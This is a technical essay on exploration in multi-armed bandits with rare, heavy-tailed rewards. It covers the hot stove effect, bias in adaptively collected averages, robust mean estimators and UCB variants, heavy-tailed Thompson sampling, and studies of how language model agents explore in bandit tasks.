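Suppose an agent knows that the safe arm pays 0.5. It pulls the jackpot arm 100 times and chooses greedily from then on. In 90.5% of runs, none of those pulls hits the jackpot. The agent then estimates the jackpot arm's average reward as 0 and switches to the safe arm, even though the jackpot arm is better on average. It never pulls the jackpot arm again, so its estimate stays at 0.

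Now suppose a single jackpot arrives on pull 100. The average jumps to 10 and then falls as 1,000/n while zeros come in, so it stays above 0.5 until pull 2,000. If the agent uses the Gaussian posterior with an assumed standard deviation of 1, its reported uncertainty falls from 0.1 to 0.022 over those 1,900 pulls. Without a jackpot, the reported uncertainty stays at 0.1. The jackpot therefore reduces it by a factor of 4.5, almost entirely through the extra pulls it leads the agent to make.

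The extra pulls are real evidence, so the agent should become surer. Like the reported standard error, the true one falls by a factor of 4.5, from 3.16 to 0.71. The reported figure is about 32 times too small throughout, but its proportional fall is justified. (On the Pareto arm, the typical error would fall only by a factor of 2.7.) The beta agent, whose model fits the arm, also becomes surer. If it saw only zeros after the jackpot, its standard deviation would fall from 1.28 to 0.47 over the same pulls.

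The extra pulls also correct the estimate, which was 9 too high after the jackpot, but they can overcorrect it. There is a 15% chance of no second jackpot in 1,900 pulls, in which case the agent leaves the better arm because its estimated average has become too low.

Later jackpots only postpone the risk. Think of the zeros that the agent can still see before leaving as a budget u. Each pull uses up one, and each jackpot adds 2,000. For a process like this, the chance of ever running out is about

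e^(−zu/1000), where z = 1 − e^(−2z), so z ≈ 0.797.

With u = 1,900, the chance is 22%. About 92.5% of greedy agents end up on the safe arm permanently, including those that left after the trial.

A good prior helps, but less than one might expect. If the beta agent chose greedily, its prior would keep it on the jackpot arm through the first 1,000 zeros. Its budget would then start at 1,000, and it would still have a 45% chance of eventually abandoning the arm.

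Wrongly dropping the jackpot arm also loses far more reward than wrongly staying with a poor one. For example, a poor arm that yields 1,000 only once in 10,000 pulls has a mean reward of 0.1. An agent that wins on pull 100 of that arm stays with it for about 2,375 more pulls on average, losing about 950 in expected reward. An agent that wrongly drops the jackpot arm loses about 500,000 over a million rounds.

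### Why averages come out too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this asymmetry biases the averages that bandit algorithms produce. Their theorem assumes that, all else being equal, a higher average never makes the algorithm less likely to choose an arm, and that when the algorithm passes over an arm, that arm's rewards don't affect the choice among the others. Under these conditions, an arm's expected average at any given time is at most its true mean. This is because the algorithm pulls an arm more after lucky rewards, which brings the high average back towards the true mean, but pulls it less after unlucky ones, so the low average stays.

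Two fair coins that each pay 1 for heads can show the effect. An agent flips each coin once, then flips the one that did better, choosing the first coin if they tie. The first coin therefore gets a second flip unless it showed tails and the other showed heads. By Nie and colleagues' formula, the first coin's expected average payoff is 0.4375, below its true mean of 0.5.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact expression:

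bias = −Cov(average reward, number of pulls) / E[number of pulls].

The greedy agent's estimates are severely biased. Right after the 100-pull trial, the averages of many agents have a mean of exactly 1, because about 90% are at 0 and nearly all the rest are at 10. If the experiment ends after 1,000 rounds, the unlucky agents still have an average of 0, while the lucky ones have kept pulling, and the mean of their averages has fallen from 10.5 to 1.95. Each lucky agent's correction was justified, but together these corrections lowered the mean over all agents to 0.19, which is far too low. The formula gives the same result, a bias of −0.81, because the covariance is 151 and the expected number of pulls is 186.

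Shin and colleagues show that the bias is instead positive when good results end an experiment, or when an analyst picks the arm that looks best. An analyst who looked only at agents still pulling the jackpot arm after 1,000 rounds would see the average of 1.95, almost twice the true mean. If the agent instead stopped at its first jackpot, its expected average at that point would be 6.9. Both papers assume only that each arm has a finite mean, so their results hold for the Pareto arm too.

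In organisation theory, Denrell and March described the same asymmetry in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either. Learners who avoid options that have gone badly stop collecting the information that could correct their judgment, so they tend to turn against risky options. The jackpot arm can cause this without unusual bad luck, because pulling it normally produces a run of zeros.

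An exploration bonus weakens the effect. In simulations with three arms and normally distributed rewards, Nie and colleagues found that the best arm's bias quickly approached zero under a UCB algorithm but levelled off below zero under a greedy one. UCB1's bonus for a neglected arm keeps growing with the number of rounds, so the agent always returns to it eventually. But a jackpot arm that has produced only zeros gets about 8 ln t pulls in t rounds against the safe arm, so it would take about 10⁵⁴ rounds to reach 1,000 pulls, enough for one jackpot on average. Unless something forces the agent to explore more, it will in practice keep its early estimate.

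### Noise or change

How an agent should respond to a jackpot also depends on whether it treats the reward as noise or as a change in the arm's mean. In *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), Piray calls the amount of noise "stochasticity" and the mean's tendency to drift "volatility". Both make an agent less certain of the current mean, but Piray argues that they should affect exploration in opposite ways.

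The model behind the argument is the Kalman filter. The agent has an estimate m with variance P. The arm's mean drifts with variance v per round, and each reward r has noise variance s. After a pull,

K = (P + v) / (P + v + s)

new estimate = m + K(r − m)

new variance = (1 − K)(P + v).

The gain K is the fraction of the surprise added to the estimate. If the agent doesn't pull the arm, the estimate stays the same and the variance grows by v.

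Suppose two agents have each seen 99 zeros, then the jackpot. One attributes all the arm's variability to noise, with s = 999 and v = 0. Its gain is about 0.01, so it estimates 10 with a standard deviation of 3.2. The other attributes it to change, with s = 1 and v = 999. Its gain is 0.999, so it estimates 999 with a standard deviation of 1. After one more zero, the noise agent's estimate is 9.9, while the change agent's falls to about 1 because it depends almost entirely on the last reward.

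The agent can use the next rewards to tell which explanation is right, but smaller changes take longer to rule out. If the jackpot rate might have risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, about 22 zeros in a row shift the odds tenfold towards the old rate. If it might have risen only to 1 in 100, the same shift takes about 254 zeros.

To work out how much exploration is worth, Piray imagines an agent that can either keep pulling an arm or retire on a fixed salary. The arm's value is the lowest salary at which the agent would retire at once, which equals the estimated mean plus an exploration bonus. Piray proves that, for a given P, the bonus never falls when volatility rises and never rises when noise rises. Volatility makes new observations more useful because the mean may have moved since the last one, while noise makes each observation less useful. The noise result follows because an agent with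 clean observations could always add noise to them itself, so it can do at least as well as an agent with noisy ones.

In simulations with four arms and 200 steps, ignoring this distinction increased regret. When the arms differed only in noise, an agent that never explored on purpose had an average discounted regret of 84.5. UCB and Thompson sampling did worse, with 100.1 and 104.8, while Piray's method, CAUSE, had 74.0. When the arms differed only in volatility, regret was 323 for the agent that never explored on purpose, about 140 for UCB and Thompson sampling, and 103 for CAUSE.

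The jackpot arm never changes, so noise is the correct explanation. By Piray's argument, it deserves a smaller bonus than a quieter arm with the same P. The size of the reduction depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Piray's simulations discount rewards by 5% per step, which amounts to planning about 20 rounds ahead. The jackpot arm has only a 2% chance of paying anything in 20 rounds, so there is little to gain from studying it. An agent that plans a million rounds ahead should be willing to pull it thousands of times. The theorem gives only the direction of the adjustment, so it does not justify dropping a noisy arm after 100 zeros. Piray's proofs and simulations also assume normal rewards, so whether the result holds for other distributions remains open.

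Piray also tested an agent that cannot learn how noisy the arms are and therefore attributes the noise to volatility. It explored the noisy arms 2.6 times as often as an agent that inferred both noise and volatility. With the jackpot arm, this mistake would offer some protection from the hot stove effect, because an agent that expects arms to change becomes less certain about an arm it has left and returns to it. But it would then estimate the arm's value almost entirely from the latest reward.

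### People and language models with rare payoffs

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) observed language models doing something close to judging options by the latest reward. They had 110 people and two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose 100 times between the same two options. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky option lost 1 point with probability 0.9 and gained 10 with probability 0.1. Another task reversed the signs, so the risky option usually gained 1 point and occasionally lost 10. The ranges for the models cover two ways of presenting the earlier rounds.

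| | Rare gain of 10 | Rare loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the risky option | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| People choosing the risky option | 28% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14–16% | 74–85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33–49% | 82–90% |

Both people and models mostly chose the option with the lower mean, as if they gave the rare payoff too little weight. Psychologists have long observed this in people who learn the odds from experience, whereas people who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight.

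The reasons seem to differ, however. Averaged over four tasks, the models picked whichever option had just paid more in 78% to 91% of choices, compared with 67% for people. A rare payoff strongly affected a model's next choice, but the effect was almost gone one round later. People were less likely to choose the risky option again after winning 10 from it (33% of the time) than after losing 1 (52%). Psychologists call this "surprise triggers change", and none of the models showed it.

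These results are not an example of the hot stove effect, because participants saw what both options had paid after every choice and so kept receiving information about an option they avoided. They also saw about ten rare payoffs in 100 rounds, which is plenty to learn from. The neglect of rare payoffs must therefore come from how people and models use the feedback they receive. If the feedback covered only the chosen option, biased sampling could add to this neglect.

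Newer models can do much better at this kind of arithmetic. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) asked 20 models and 360 people to choose between two gambles, given either the odds or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people, on gambles similar to classic ones in which people depart from expected value. Replacing the odds with a history moved every leading model away from maximising expected payoff, moderately for the reasoning models and by a large amount for the conversational ones. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two types.

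Averaging past rewards more accurately would not help an agent with the jackpot arm. In Ge and colleagues' gambles, the rarest payoff has probability 0.1, so even a history of 20 payoffs includes it 88% of the time. But a history of 100 pulls of the jackpot arm usually contains only zeros. A model that averages them correctly gets 0 and makes the same choice as the greedy agent. To do better, it would have to allow for rewards it has never seen.

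### Language models that choose their own data

A language model playing a bandit sees only the rewards of the arms it picks, so its earlier choices determine the evidence for its later ones. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits whose rewards were either normally distributed or limited to 0 and 1. Some agents learned from worked examples of UCB and others by reinforcement learning, including one that was rewarded whenever its choice matched UCB's.

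Training improved average performance but made the agents more likely to give up on the best arm. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models over 64 runs of 300 rounds each, with five arms and normally distributed rewards.

| | Share of rounds on the best arm | Runs that never chose the best arm again after round 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on worked examples of UCB | 81.3% | 6.2% |
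| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB itself | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The percentages in the last column come from few runs. UCB lost the best arm in three runs and the agent rewarded for matching UCB lost it in six, a difference too small to prove much. But all four trained versions lost it in at least three runs, while the untrained model never did.

The written reasoning of the agent rewarded for matching UCB offers an explanation. In 98% of cases it mentioned a formula with the bonus

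C × √(ln(N + 1) / N),

where N is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. The standard bonus has the logarithm of the total number of rounds in place of ln(N + 1), so it grows while an arm is neglected. The learned bonus stays fixed until the agent pulls the arm again. An arm that falls behind may therefore never get another chance. With Chen and colleagues' value of C, 0.5, an agent that followed the formula exactly would drop the jackpot arm after a single zero, because the arm's total would be 0.42 and the safe arm's would stay above 0.5. The teacher would hardly do better. UCB with the same constant would give an arm that paid only zeros about nine pulls in 10,000 rounds.

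The prompts would cause a further problem with heavy tails because they listed only each arm's number of pulls and average reward. An agent told "100 pulls, average 10" cannot know whether the arm gave a reward of 10 every time or 1,000 once and nothing otherwise. Those two numbers are all the agent needs when rewards are normal with a known variance, but they don't show that the jackpot arm's whole average comes from one reward.

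Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, had GPT-4o carry out the steps of Thompson sampling. One copy of the model kept a written posterior, another drew a plausible set of mean rewards from it, and a third chose the best arm under that draw. They tested this setup for 100 rounds on five arms with rewards of 1 or 0. One arm had a mean reward of 0.6 and the other four had a mean of 0.4. Given a Beta prior in words, the model kept correct counts of successes and failures without further instruction.

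Drawing from the posterior was harder. At sampling temperatures up to 1 (temperature sets how random a model's output is), the draws often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, and the agent behaved greedily in many runs. At 1.2, it had lower regret than ordinary Thompson sampling over the 100 rounds, though this result comes from only 20 runs. So an agent can record its uncertainty sensibly and still explore too little, because its choices don't make full use of that record.

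### Extracting an uncertainty estimate from a language model

Other methods calculate a model's uncertainty from its predictions. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) starts with the variance of the model's prediction for the next reward, given the rewards so far. The method then adds one imagined observation to the prompt, with a result drawn from the model's own predictions, and calculates the average variance that remains. If the model's predictions follow Bayesian inference, the difference between the two variances is a lower bound on its epistemic variance.

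One experiment used this estimate of epistemic uncertainty as the bonus in a UCB algorithm, with Qwen2.5-14B and five arms that gave a reward of 1 or 0. No run in any of the six settings abandoned the best arm in the second half. When the bonus was the total variance, which includes the noise, between 10% and 80% of runs did. The average regret over the worst 30% of runs was also lower with the epistemic estimate in every setting. The total variance had lower average regret over all runs in two of the six settings, so separating epistemic uncertainty from noise helped mainly by preventing very bad runs.

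The estimate would be far too small for the jackpot arm, even if the language model were a perfect Bayesian. After 99 zeros, the beta agent's true epistemic variance is 0.83. One imagined pull would nearly always be another zero, and the expected reduction in variance is 0.00075, about a thousandth of the true value. The estimate is also too small for ordinary arms, though by less. For an arm that pays 1 or 0, starting from a uniform prior, the expected reduction from one imagined pull is 1/(n + 3) of the epistemic variance after n real pulls. A larger constant in front of the bonus cannot correct this, because the shortfall grows with the number of pulls. Imagining many pulls instead of one would tighten the bound but take more compute.

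Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, use a simpler measure. Their agent asks the model several times to predict an arm's reward, then adds the standard deviation of the answers to their average. They tested it with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on film recommendations with normally distributed noise, and on sorting customer messages and questions into categories, with a reward of 1 for a correct label. When the reward depended on the meaning of a text, the best version had lower regret than the numerical bandits, 2.6 against 8.2 or more in one task. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, a standard linear bandit had lower regret, 36.6 against 54.2. Simple bandits that used numerical representations of the text often matched the language models at sorting messages, at a fraction of the cost.

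Berdica and colleagues note that their standard deviation mixes epistemic uncertainty with the randomness of the model's sampling. It also has the same weakness as an ensemble whose members share all their data. After 99 zeros, the answers could easily all be 0, which would make the standard deviation 0 as well.

None of these six tests of language models used heavy-tailed rewards.

| | Rewards | Sees only the chosen arm's rewards | Uncertainty estimate |
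|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Plonsky | rarest has probability 0.1 | no | none |
| Ge and colleagues | rarest has probability 0.1 | no | none |
| Chen and colleagues | normal, or 1 and 0 | yes | only the bonuses in the written reasoning |
| Arumugam and Griffiths | 1 and 0 | yes | written posterior |
| Jayasekera and colleagues | 1 and 0 | yes | epistemic variance |
| Berdica and colleagues | normal noise, or 1 and 0 | yes | spread of repeated predictions |

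The last three combined an uncertainty estimate with choices, but in the bandit tasks they judged the estimate mainly by the quality of those choices. They did not check whether it matched the actual error in an arm's mean. The experiments therefore can't show whether a jackpot would make a language model agent more or less certain of an arm, or whether that change would be justified.

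## Estimators built for heavy tails

Most of the agents discussed so far estimate an arm's mean by averaging its rewards, so a single very large reward can push the estimate far from the truth. Statisticians have built estimators that limit the influence of any one reward and have proved how wide a confidence interval around them must be. These proofs rely on an assumption about the tail, usually a known bound on one of the reward distribution's moments.

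An interval around the average may have to be very wide to give high confidence. Let δ be the probability that the interval misses the true mean after n pulls. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) explains that if an agent knows only that the variance is σ², the interval has to extend about σ/√(nδ) to each side. For normal rewards, σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) is enough. After 1,000 pulls of the jackpot arm, σ/√n is 1, so the two distances are 3.2 and 2.4 at 90% confidence, but 1,000 and 5.4 at a failure rate of one in a million. Bandit algorithms need failure rates that low because they rely on their intervals in every round.

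### Three robust estimators

The truncated mean ignores rewards that are too large. In the version that Bubeck and colleagues use, the agent knows a bound u on the moment of order 1 + ε. It counts the s-th reward as zero if its size exceeds

(us / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)),

and then averages as usual. For the jackpot arm, ε can be 1 and u is 1,000, the average squared reward. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 18 on the first pull and 183 on the hundredth, and it reaches 1,000 only after about 3,000 pulls.

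Median of means splits the rewards into k blocks of m rewards each, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block average has at least a 75% chance of lying within 2σ/√m of the true mean. The median can lie further away only if at least half the block averages do. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8), which falls quickly as the number of blocks grows.

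Catoni's estimator reduces the weight of large rewards gradually. The ordinary average is the number y for which the differences r − y, taken over all rewards r, add up to zero. Catoni replaces each difference with ψ(a(r − y)), where

ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

ψ(x) is almost equal to x for small x but grows only logarithmically for large x. The constant a is roughly √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nσ²)), so the agent must know the variance or a bound on it.

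The table shows all three estimators applied to the earlier record of 99 zeros, a jackpot and 900 more zeros. The estimates use settings for 90% confidence, with 20 blocks for median of means. The widths are the distances on either side of each estimate for which theorems guarantee coverage, given the arm's true moments.

| | Estimate at pull 100 | Estimate at pull 1,000 | 90% width at pull 1,000 | One-in-a-million width at pull 1,000 |
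|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| Truncated mean | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 15 |
| Median of means | 0 | 0 | 8.9 | 21 |
| Catoni's estimator | 4.8 | 0.76 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

At 90% confidence, two of the robust estimators have wider guaranteed intervals than the sample average does. Their intervals are narrower only at the high confidence levels that bandit algorithms need.

The settings also affect the estimates. At a failure rate of one in a million, Catoni's estimate at pull 1,000 would be 0.57 instead of 0.76. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that some such dependence is unavoidable if an agent knows only that the variance is finite, because no single estimate can then be this accurate at very different levels of confidence.

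### A stable estimate with a misleading spread

Suppose the agent divides the same 1,000 pulls into 10 blocks of 100. Nine blocks average 0 and one averages 10, so the median block average is 0, although the true mean is 1. If the agent measures its uncertainty by the spread of the middle half of the block averages, it will report no uncertainty, because those averages are all 0.

Repeating the experiment would not reveal the problem, because nearly every agent would make the same error. The median is above zero only if at least five of the ten blocks contain a jackpot. In about 99.9% of runs fewer do, and the agent reports exactly 0.

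The theorem gives a very different width, 2 × 31.6/√100 = 6.3, and guarantees only 71% confidence with ten blocks. To compute this width, the agent has to know the arm's true standard deviation in advance. It could instead use the ordinary standard deviation of the block averages, 3.16. But dividing that by √10 gives 1, which is the sample standard error the agent would have computed without blocks and has the same faults.

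### Robust upper confidence bounds

Bubeck and colleagues build a bandit algorithm, robust UCB, on top of such estimators. It assumes that the agent knows ε and a bound u on every arm's moment of order 1 + ε. In round t, an arm with s pulls has the index

estimate + u^(1/(1+ε)) × (2c ln t / s)^(ε/(1+ε)),

where c depends on the estimator, and the agent pulls the arm with the highest index. The index uses a failure rate of 1/t², which reaches one in a million by round 1,000.

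The observed rewards affect the estimate but not the width, so the width shrinks slightly even after a jackpot, as the UCB1 bonus does. Unlike that bonus, the width is based on a bound that allows for jackpots. If the bound holds, the width covers the error in nearly all runs.

For median of means and Catoni's estimator, u bounds the moment of |X − μ|, the reward's distance from its mean, instead of the moment of the reward itself. Bubeck and colleagues say that median of means does not require knowing this bound, which is true of the estimate, but the index still contains u.

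The regret bound follows from a short argument. As long as every true mean lies within its interval, the agent pulls a worse arm only while twice that arm's width exceeds its gap Δ. Solving for the number of pulls and multiplying by the gap gives a regret of at most

2c × (2^(1+ε) u/Δ)^(1/ε) × ln T + 5Δ

for each worse arm. (The formula that Bubeck and colleagues print lacks the factor 2^(1+ε), which their argument needs. Feng, Parada and colleagues (2026) include it in *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry*, which extends the method to teams of agents that cannot communicate.) Regret still grows only logarithmically with T, even when the variance is infinite.

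For the jackpot arm and the safe arm, the constants in the bound are large. With Catoni's estimator and a million rounds, the bound allows 1.8 million pulls of the safe arm, so it guarantees nothing. Robust UCB should do much better. If both estimates are close to the true means and both arms use the variance bound of 999, the two indices are equal when the safe arm has had about 149,000 pulls, which gives a regret of about 75,000. UCB with an assumed variance of 1 had a regret of about 450,000 on the same problem, mostly because it abandoned the jackpot arm after a run of zeros. Robust UCB avoids this because the jackpot arm's width alone stays above 0.5 for that arm's first 440,000 pulls.

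The truncated mean takes constant time and memory per reward, while Catoni's estimator has to store every reward. But the truncated mean measures each reward's size from zero, so adding a constant to every reward changes its behaviour. If every reward from the jackpot arm were 100 higher, the average squared reward would rise from 1,000 to 11,200 and the width would more than triple, although the problem would be no harder. Feng and colleagues overlook this when they combine the truncated mean with a bound on distances from the mean. An arm that always gives a reward of 100 satisfies any such bound, but with a bound of 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the truncated mean would estimate the arm's value as 0 for the first 30,000 pulls.

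### What a guaranteed width costs

The exponent ε/(1+ε) determines how quickly the width shrinks with more data. Halving the width takes 2^((1+ε)/ε) times as much data. The regret bound includes the factor (1/Δ)^(1/ε), which grows as the gap Δ between two arms shrinks and they become harder to tell apart. The last column below gives this factor for Δ = 0.1.

| ε | Width shrinks as | Data to halve it | Data to cut it to a tenth | Regret factor for a gap of 0.1 |
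|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times | 10 |
| 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times | 100 |
| 0.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times | 100,000 times | 10,000 |

Better estimators could not avoid this drawback. On the pair of arms with rare rewards that Bubeck and colleagues constructed, every algorithm that does well across such problems has a long-run regret of at least 0.4 × (1/Δ)^(1/ε) × ln T. Lugosi and Mendelson prove a matching limit for estimating a single mean. Their proof for finite variance compares an arm that gives a rare reward with one that gives an equally rare penalty of the same size. Both arms may well produce only zeros, and any estimate based on those zeros must be far from the true mean of at least one arm.

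The Pareto arm shows how conservative a guarantee can be. Its tail index is 1.5, so ε must be below 0.5. The moment bound u is 1.52 for ε = 0.25 and 3.22 for ε = 0.4, and grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5. After 1,000 pulls, the truncated mean's 90% width is about 1.75 for both values of ε. After a million pulls, it is 0.44 for ε = 0.25 and 0.24 for ε = 0.4. The average's median error after 1,000 pulls is about 0.08, roughly a twentieth of the guaranteed width. The guarantee is wider because it has to cover every distribution that satisfies the moment bound, including ones that are much harder to estimate.

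In a linear bandit, regret also depends on the number of shared parameters, d. *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson, 2025) reports that researchers had misread an earlier lower bound as proof that the best algorithms were optimal. The rewards in that lower bound had moments that grew with d, which made the problem harder than the one the algorithms addressed. For ε = 0.5, the paper reduces the dependence on d from d to d^0.83 and proves that it must be at least d^0.67. The worst-case dependence on the number of rounds, T, is still T^(1/(1+ε)), as it is for separate arms.

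*Boltzmann Exploration for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) keeps the moment assumption but changes how the agent chooses. Boltzmann exploration picks each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. The paper adapts it to heavy tails and proves that its worst-case regret grows at the best possible rate. Unlike earlier robust algorithms, this one has an explicit formula for the probability of each choice. An analyst can therefore divide each recorded reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, a standard way to estimate from old data how another policy would have done. This weighting corrects for the agent pulling lucky arms more often. It can also make the tail problem worse, because a jackpot of 1,000 from an arm chosen with probability 0.01 enters the calculation as 100,000.

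### When the outlier is the prize

Robust statistics grew partly out of concern about bad data. If the reward of 1,000 were a recording error, ignoring it would be correct. Lugosi and Mendelson describe a trimmed mean that uses half the data to estimate extreme quantiles and clips the other half at those values. It remains accurate even if an adversary corrupts part of the data.

Jackpots are real rewards, and they are the jackpot arm's only source of value. At 90% confidence, the trimmed mean would typically clip every jackpot to zero until the agent had made about 47,000 pulls. An agent that discards or clips rewards estimates the mean of a different distribution, and its uncertainty about that mean may be accurate.

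For example, suppose an agent clips all rewards to between 0 and 1, much as the agents in the Atari experiments usually do. This restores the assumption behind UCB1, so its guarantee holds again. The agent correctly learns that the jackpot arm's clipped mean is 0.001 and the safe arm's is 0.5, so it prefers the safe arm. Its uncertainty falls because it is learning, but it is learning the clipped means instead of the true ones. The jackpot arm would have the higher clipped mean only if the clipping level were above 500.

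Fixed clipping doesn't always reverse the ranking. Clipping the Pareto arm's rewards at C ≥ 1/3 lowers their mean to 1 − 0.385/√C. At C = 1 the clipped mean is 0.615, still above the safe arm's 0.5, because ordinary rewards contribute much of the Pareto arm's value.

Robust bandit algorithms don't use a fixed truncation level. For the truncated mean, the level B rises with the number of pulls, so the agent eventually counts rewards of any size. Under the moment bound, rewards above B contribute at most u/B^ε to the mean. As B rises, this omitted contribution shrinks at the same rate as the confidence interval's width, which is large enough to cover it.

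For the jackpot arm with u = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the truncated mean stays at 0 for the first 3,000 pulls. Its expected value reaches 0.5 after 6,000 pulls and 0.9 after 30,000. It approaches 1 slowly because each reward keeps the limit that applied when it arrived, so the agent never counts an early jackpot. Catoni's estimator recovers faster. With settings for 90% confidence, a single jackpot counts for 48% of its value at 100 pulls, 76% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. Median of means changes abruptly once a block is more likely than not to contain a jackpot, which takes 693 pulls per block. With blocks of 700, the typical estimate jumps from 0 to 1.43.

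Raising the truncation limit therefore resolves the objection if the moment bound is true, the agent bases its choices on the whole interval, and it can make enough pulls. An agent that chose by the truncated mean alone would prefer the safe arm after 1,000 pulls, just like an agent that clipped its rewards.

The agent loses this protection if its assumed bound is false. If it assumes u = 1 for the jackpot arm, then after only 48 pulls its interval around 0 is too narrow to include the true mean, and it would not count a jackpot until about pull three million. Genalti and Metelli prove that an agent with no bound must incur higher regret.

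### Heavy-tailed likelihoods

A Bayesian agent can allow for heavy tails by replacing the normal distribution in its model with a heavier-tailed one. In *Thompson Sampling on Symmetric α-Stable Bandits*, Dubey and Pentland (2019) use stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent draws are added together. The normal distribution is the only stable distribution with finite variance. Dubey and Pentland assume that rewards are symmetric around the mean and that the agent knows the scale and the tail index, which is between 1 and 2.

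Their method treats each reward rᵢ as normal with its own variance, λᵢσ². Given the λs, and a normal prior with mean m₀ and variance σ², the posterior for the arm's mean has

mean = (Σ rᵢ/λᵢ + m₀) / (Σ 1/λᵢ + 1)

variance = σ² / (Σ 1/λᵢ + 1).

Each reward therefore has a weight of 1/λᵢ. The agent doesn't observe the λs, so it infers them from the rewards. An extreme reward probably has a large λ, so it gets little weight in the estimate and adds little to the precision.

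Student's t distribution belongs to the same family of mixtures and has a simple formula for the weights. With ν degrees of freedom, a scale of 1 and a current estimate of m, the expected weight of a reward r is

(ν + 1) / (ν + (r − m)²).

For ν = 3 and an estimate of 0, a zero has a weight of 1.33 and a jackpot 0.000004. After 99 zeros, the agent reports about 0 ± 0.087. A jackpot on the hundredth pull barely changes either number. A reward of 1.7 would move the estimate nearly 300 times as far as a reward of 1,000. Statisticians have known since the 1970s that if the likelihood has a heavier tail than the prior, an observation's effect on the posterior can fall to zero as the observation becomes more extreme.

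This is sensible for a symmetric distribution, since a reward of −1,000 would have been as likely as one of 1,000 and neither is strong evidence about the centre. But the jackpot arm has no negative rewards to balance its prizes. More data makes the error worse in this model, because a jackpot's influence doesn't grow with the sample as it does under a rising truncation limit. The posterior settles at about 0.000003 and keeps narrowing, so the agent becomes certain that the arm is worthless however many jackpots it sees.

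Under the method's assumptions, Dubey and Pentland prove that a version with a truncated mean achieves the slowest possible growth of regret, up to logarithmic factors. Both versions beat existing algorithms in their simulations. They exclude skewed rewards because these have no such mixture representation. *Thompson Sampling on Asymmetric α-Stable Bandits* (2022) addresses skewed rewards.

In a Pareto model, as in the earlier example, a large reward lowers the estimated tail index and so raises the estimated mean. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2023) studies Thompson sampling when both the smallest possible reward κ and the tail index α are unknown, using priors proportional to α^(−k)/κ. With k of 2 or more, regret grows at the slowest possible logarithmic rate. The standard reference prior (k = 1) misses that rate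 on some problems, and with the Jeffreys prior (k = 0), another common default, regret can grow at least as fast as √T.

An agent that has seen only a few rewards can badly overestimate the tail index. Suppose the Pareto arm's true index is 1.5 and its first two rewards are 0.40 and 0.41. The maximum likelihood estimate of the index is then 2/ln(0.41/0.40), or about 81, which implies practically no large rewards. About 3.6% of runs begin with two rewards at least this close together. After these two rewards, only 0.4% of posterior draws under the Jeffreys prior put the arm's mean above the safe arm's 0.5, so the agent rarely returns to collect the rewards that would correct its estimate. Under the reference prior, the figure is 8%.

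Lee and colleagues fix this by capping the estimated tail index at the number of pulls. In the example, the cap lowers the estimate from 81 to 2, and about 80% of draws with the Jeffreys prior favour the Pareto arm. With the cap, both standard priors reach the optimal rate. The cap limits how light the agent can believe the tail is without changing the rewards, so it encourages the agent to keep looking for large ones. The method still depends on the rewards following a Pareto distribution.

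### Assuming symmetry or bounded kurtosis

Assuming that rewards are symmetric can replace the moment bound. Tamás, Szentpéteri and Csáji (2024), in *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, test whether a candidate value θ could be an arm's mean. They repeatedly reflect a random subset of the rewards around θ and compare the median of means of the original rewards with those of the reflected versions. If rewards are symmetric around θ, the original should be statistically indistinguishable from the reflected versions. The upper confidence bound is the highest θ that passes the test. For symmetric rewards, it has exactly the chosen confidence level after any number of pulls, and the agent doesn't need to know ε or u.

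On the jackpot arm, the method fails after the first run of zeros. If all 99 rewards are 0 and θ is positive, every reward lies below θ, while the flipped versions almost always have some rewards above it. The test therefore rejects every positive θ, and the upper bound is 0. The bound is still 0 after one jackpot and 900 more zeros, with the rewards split into 10 blocks. Tamás and colleagues don't claim that their method works for skewed rewards, but an agent that used it here would report that the arm's mean is certainly not positive. Assuming symmetry may be reasonable for measurement noise, but the assumption excludes an arm whose value comes from rare prizes.

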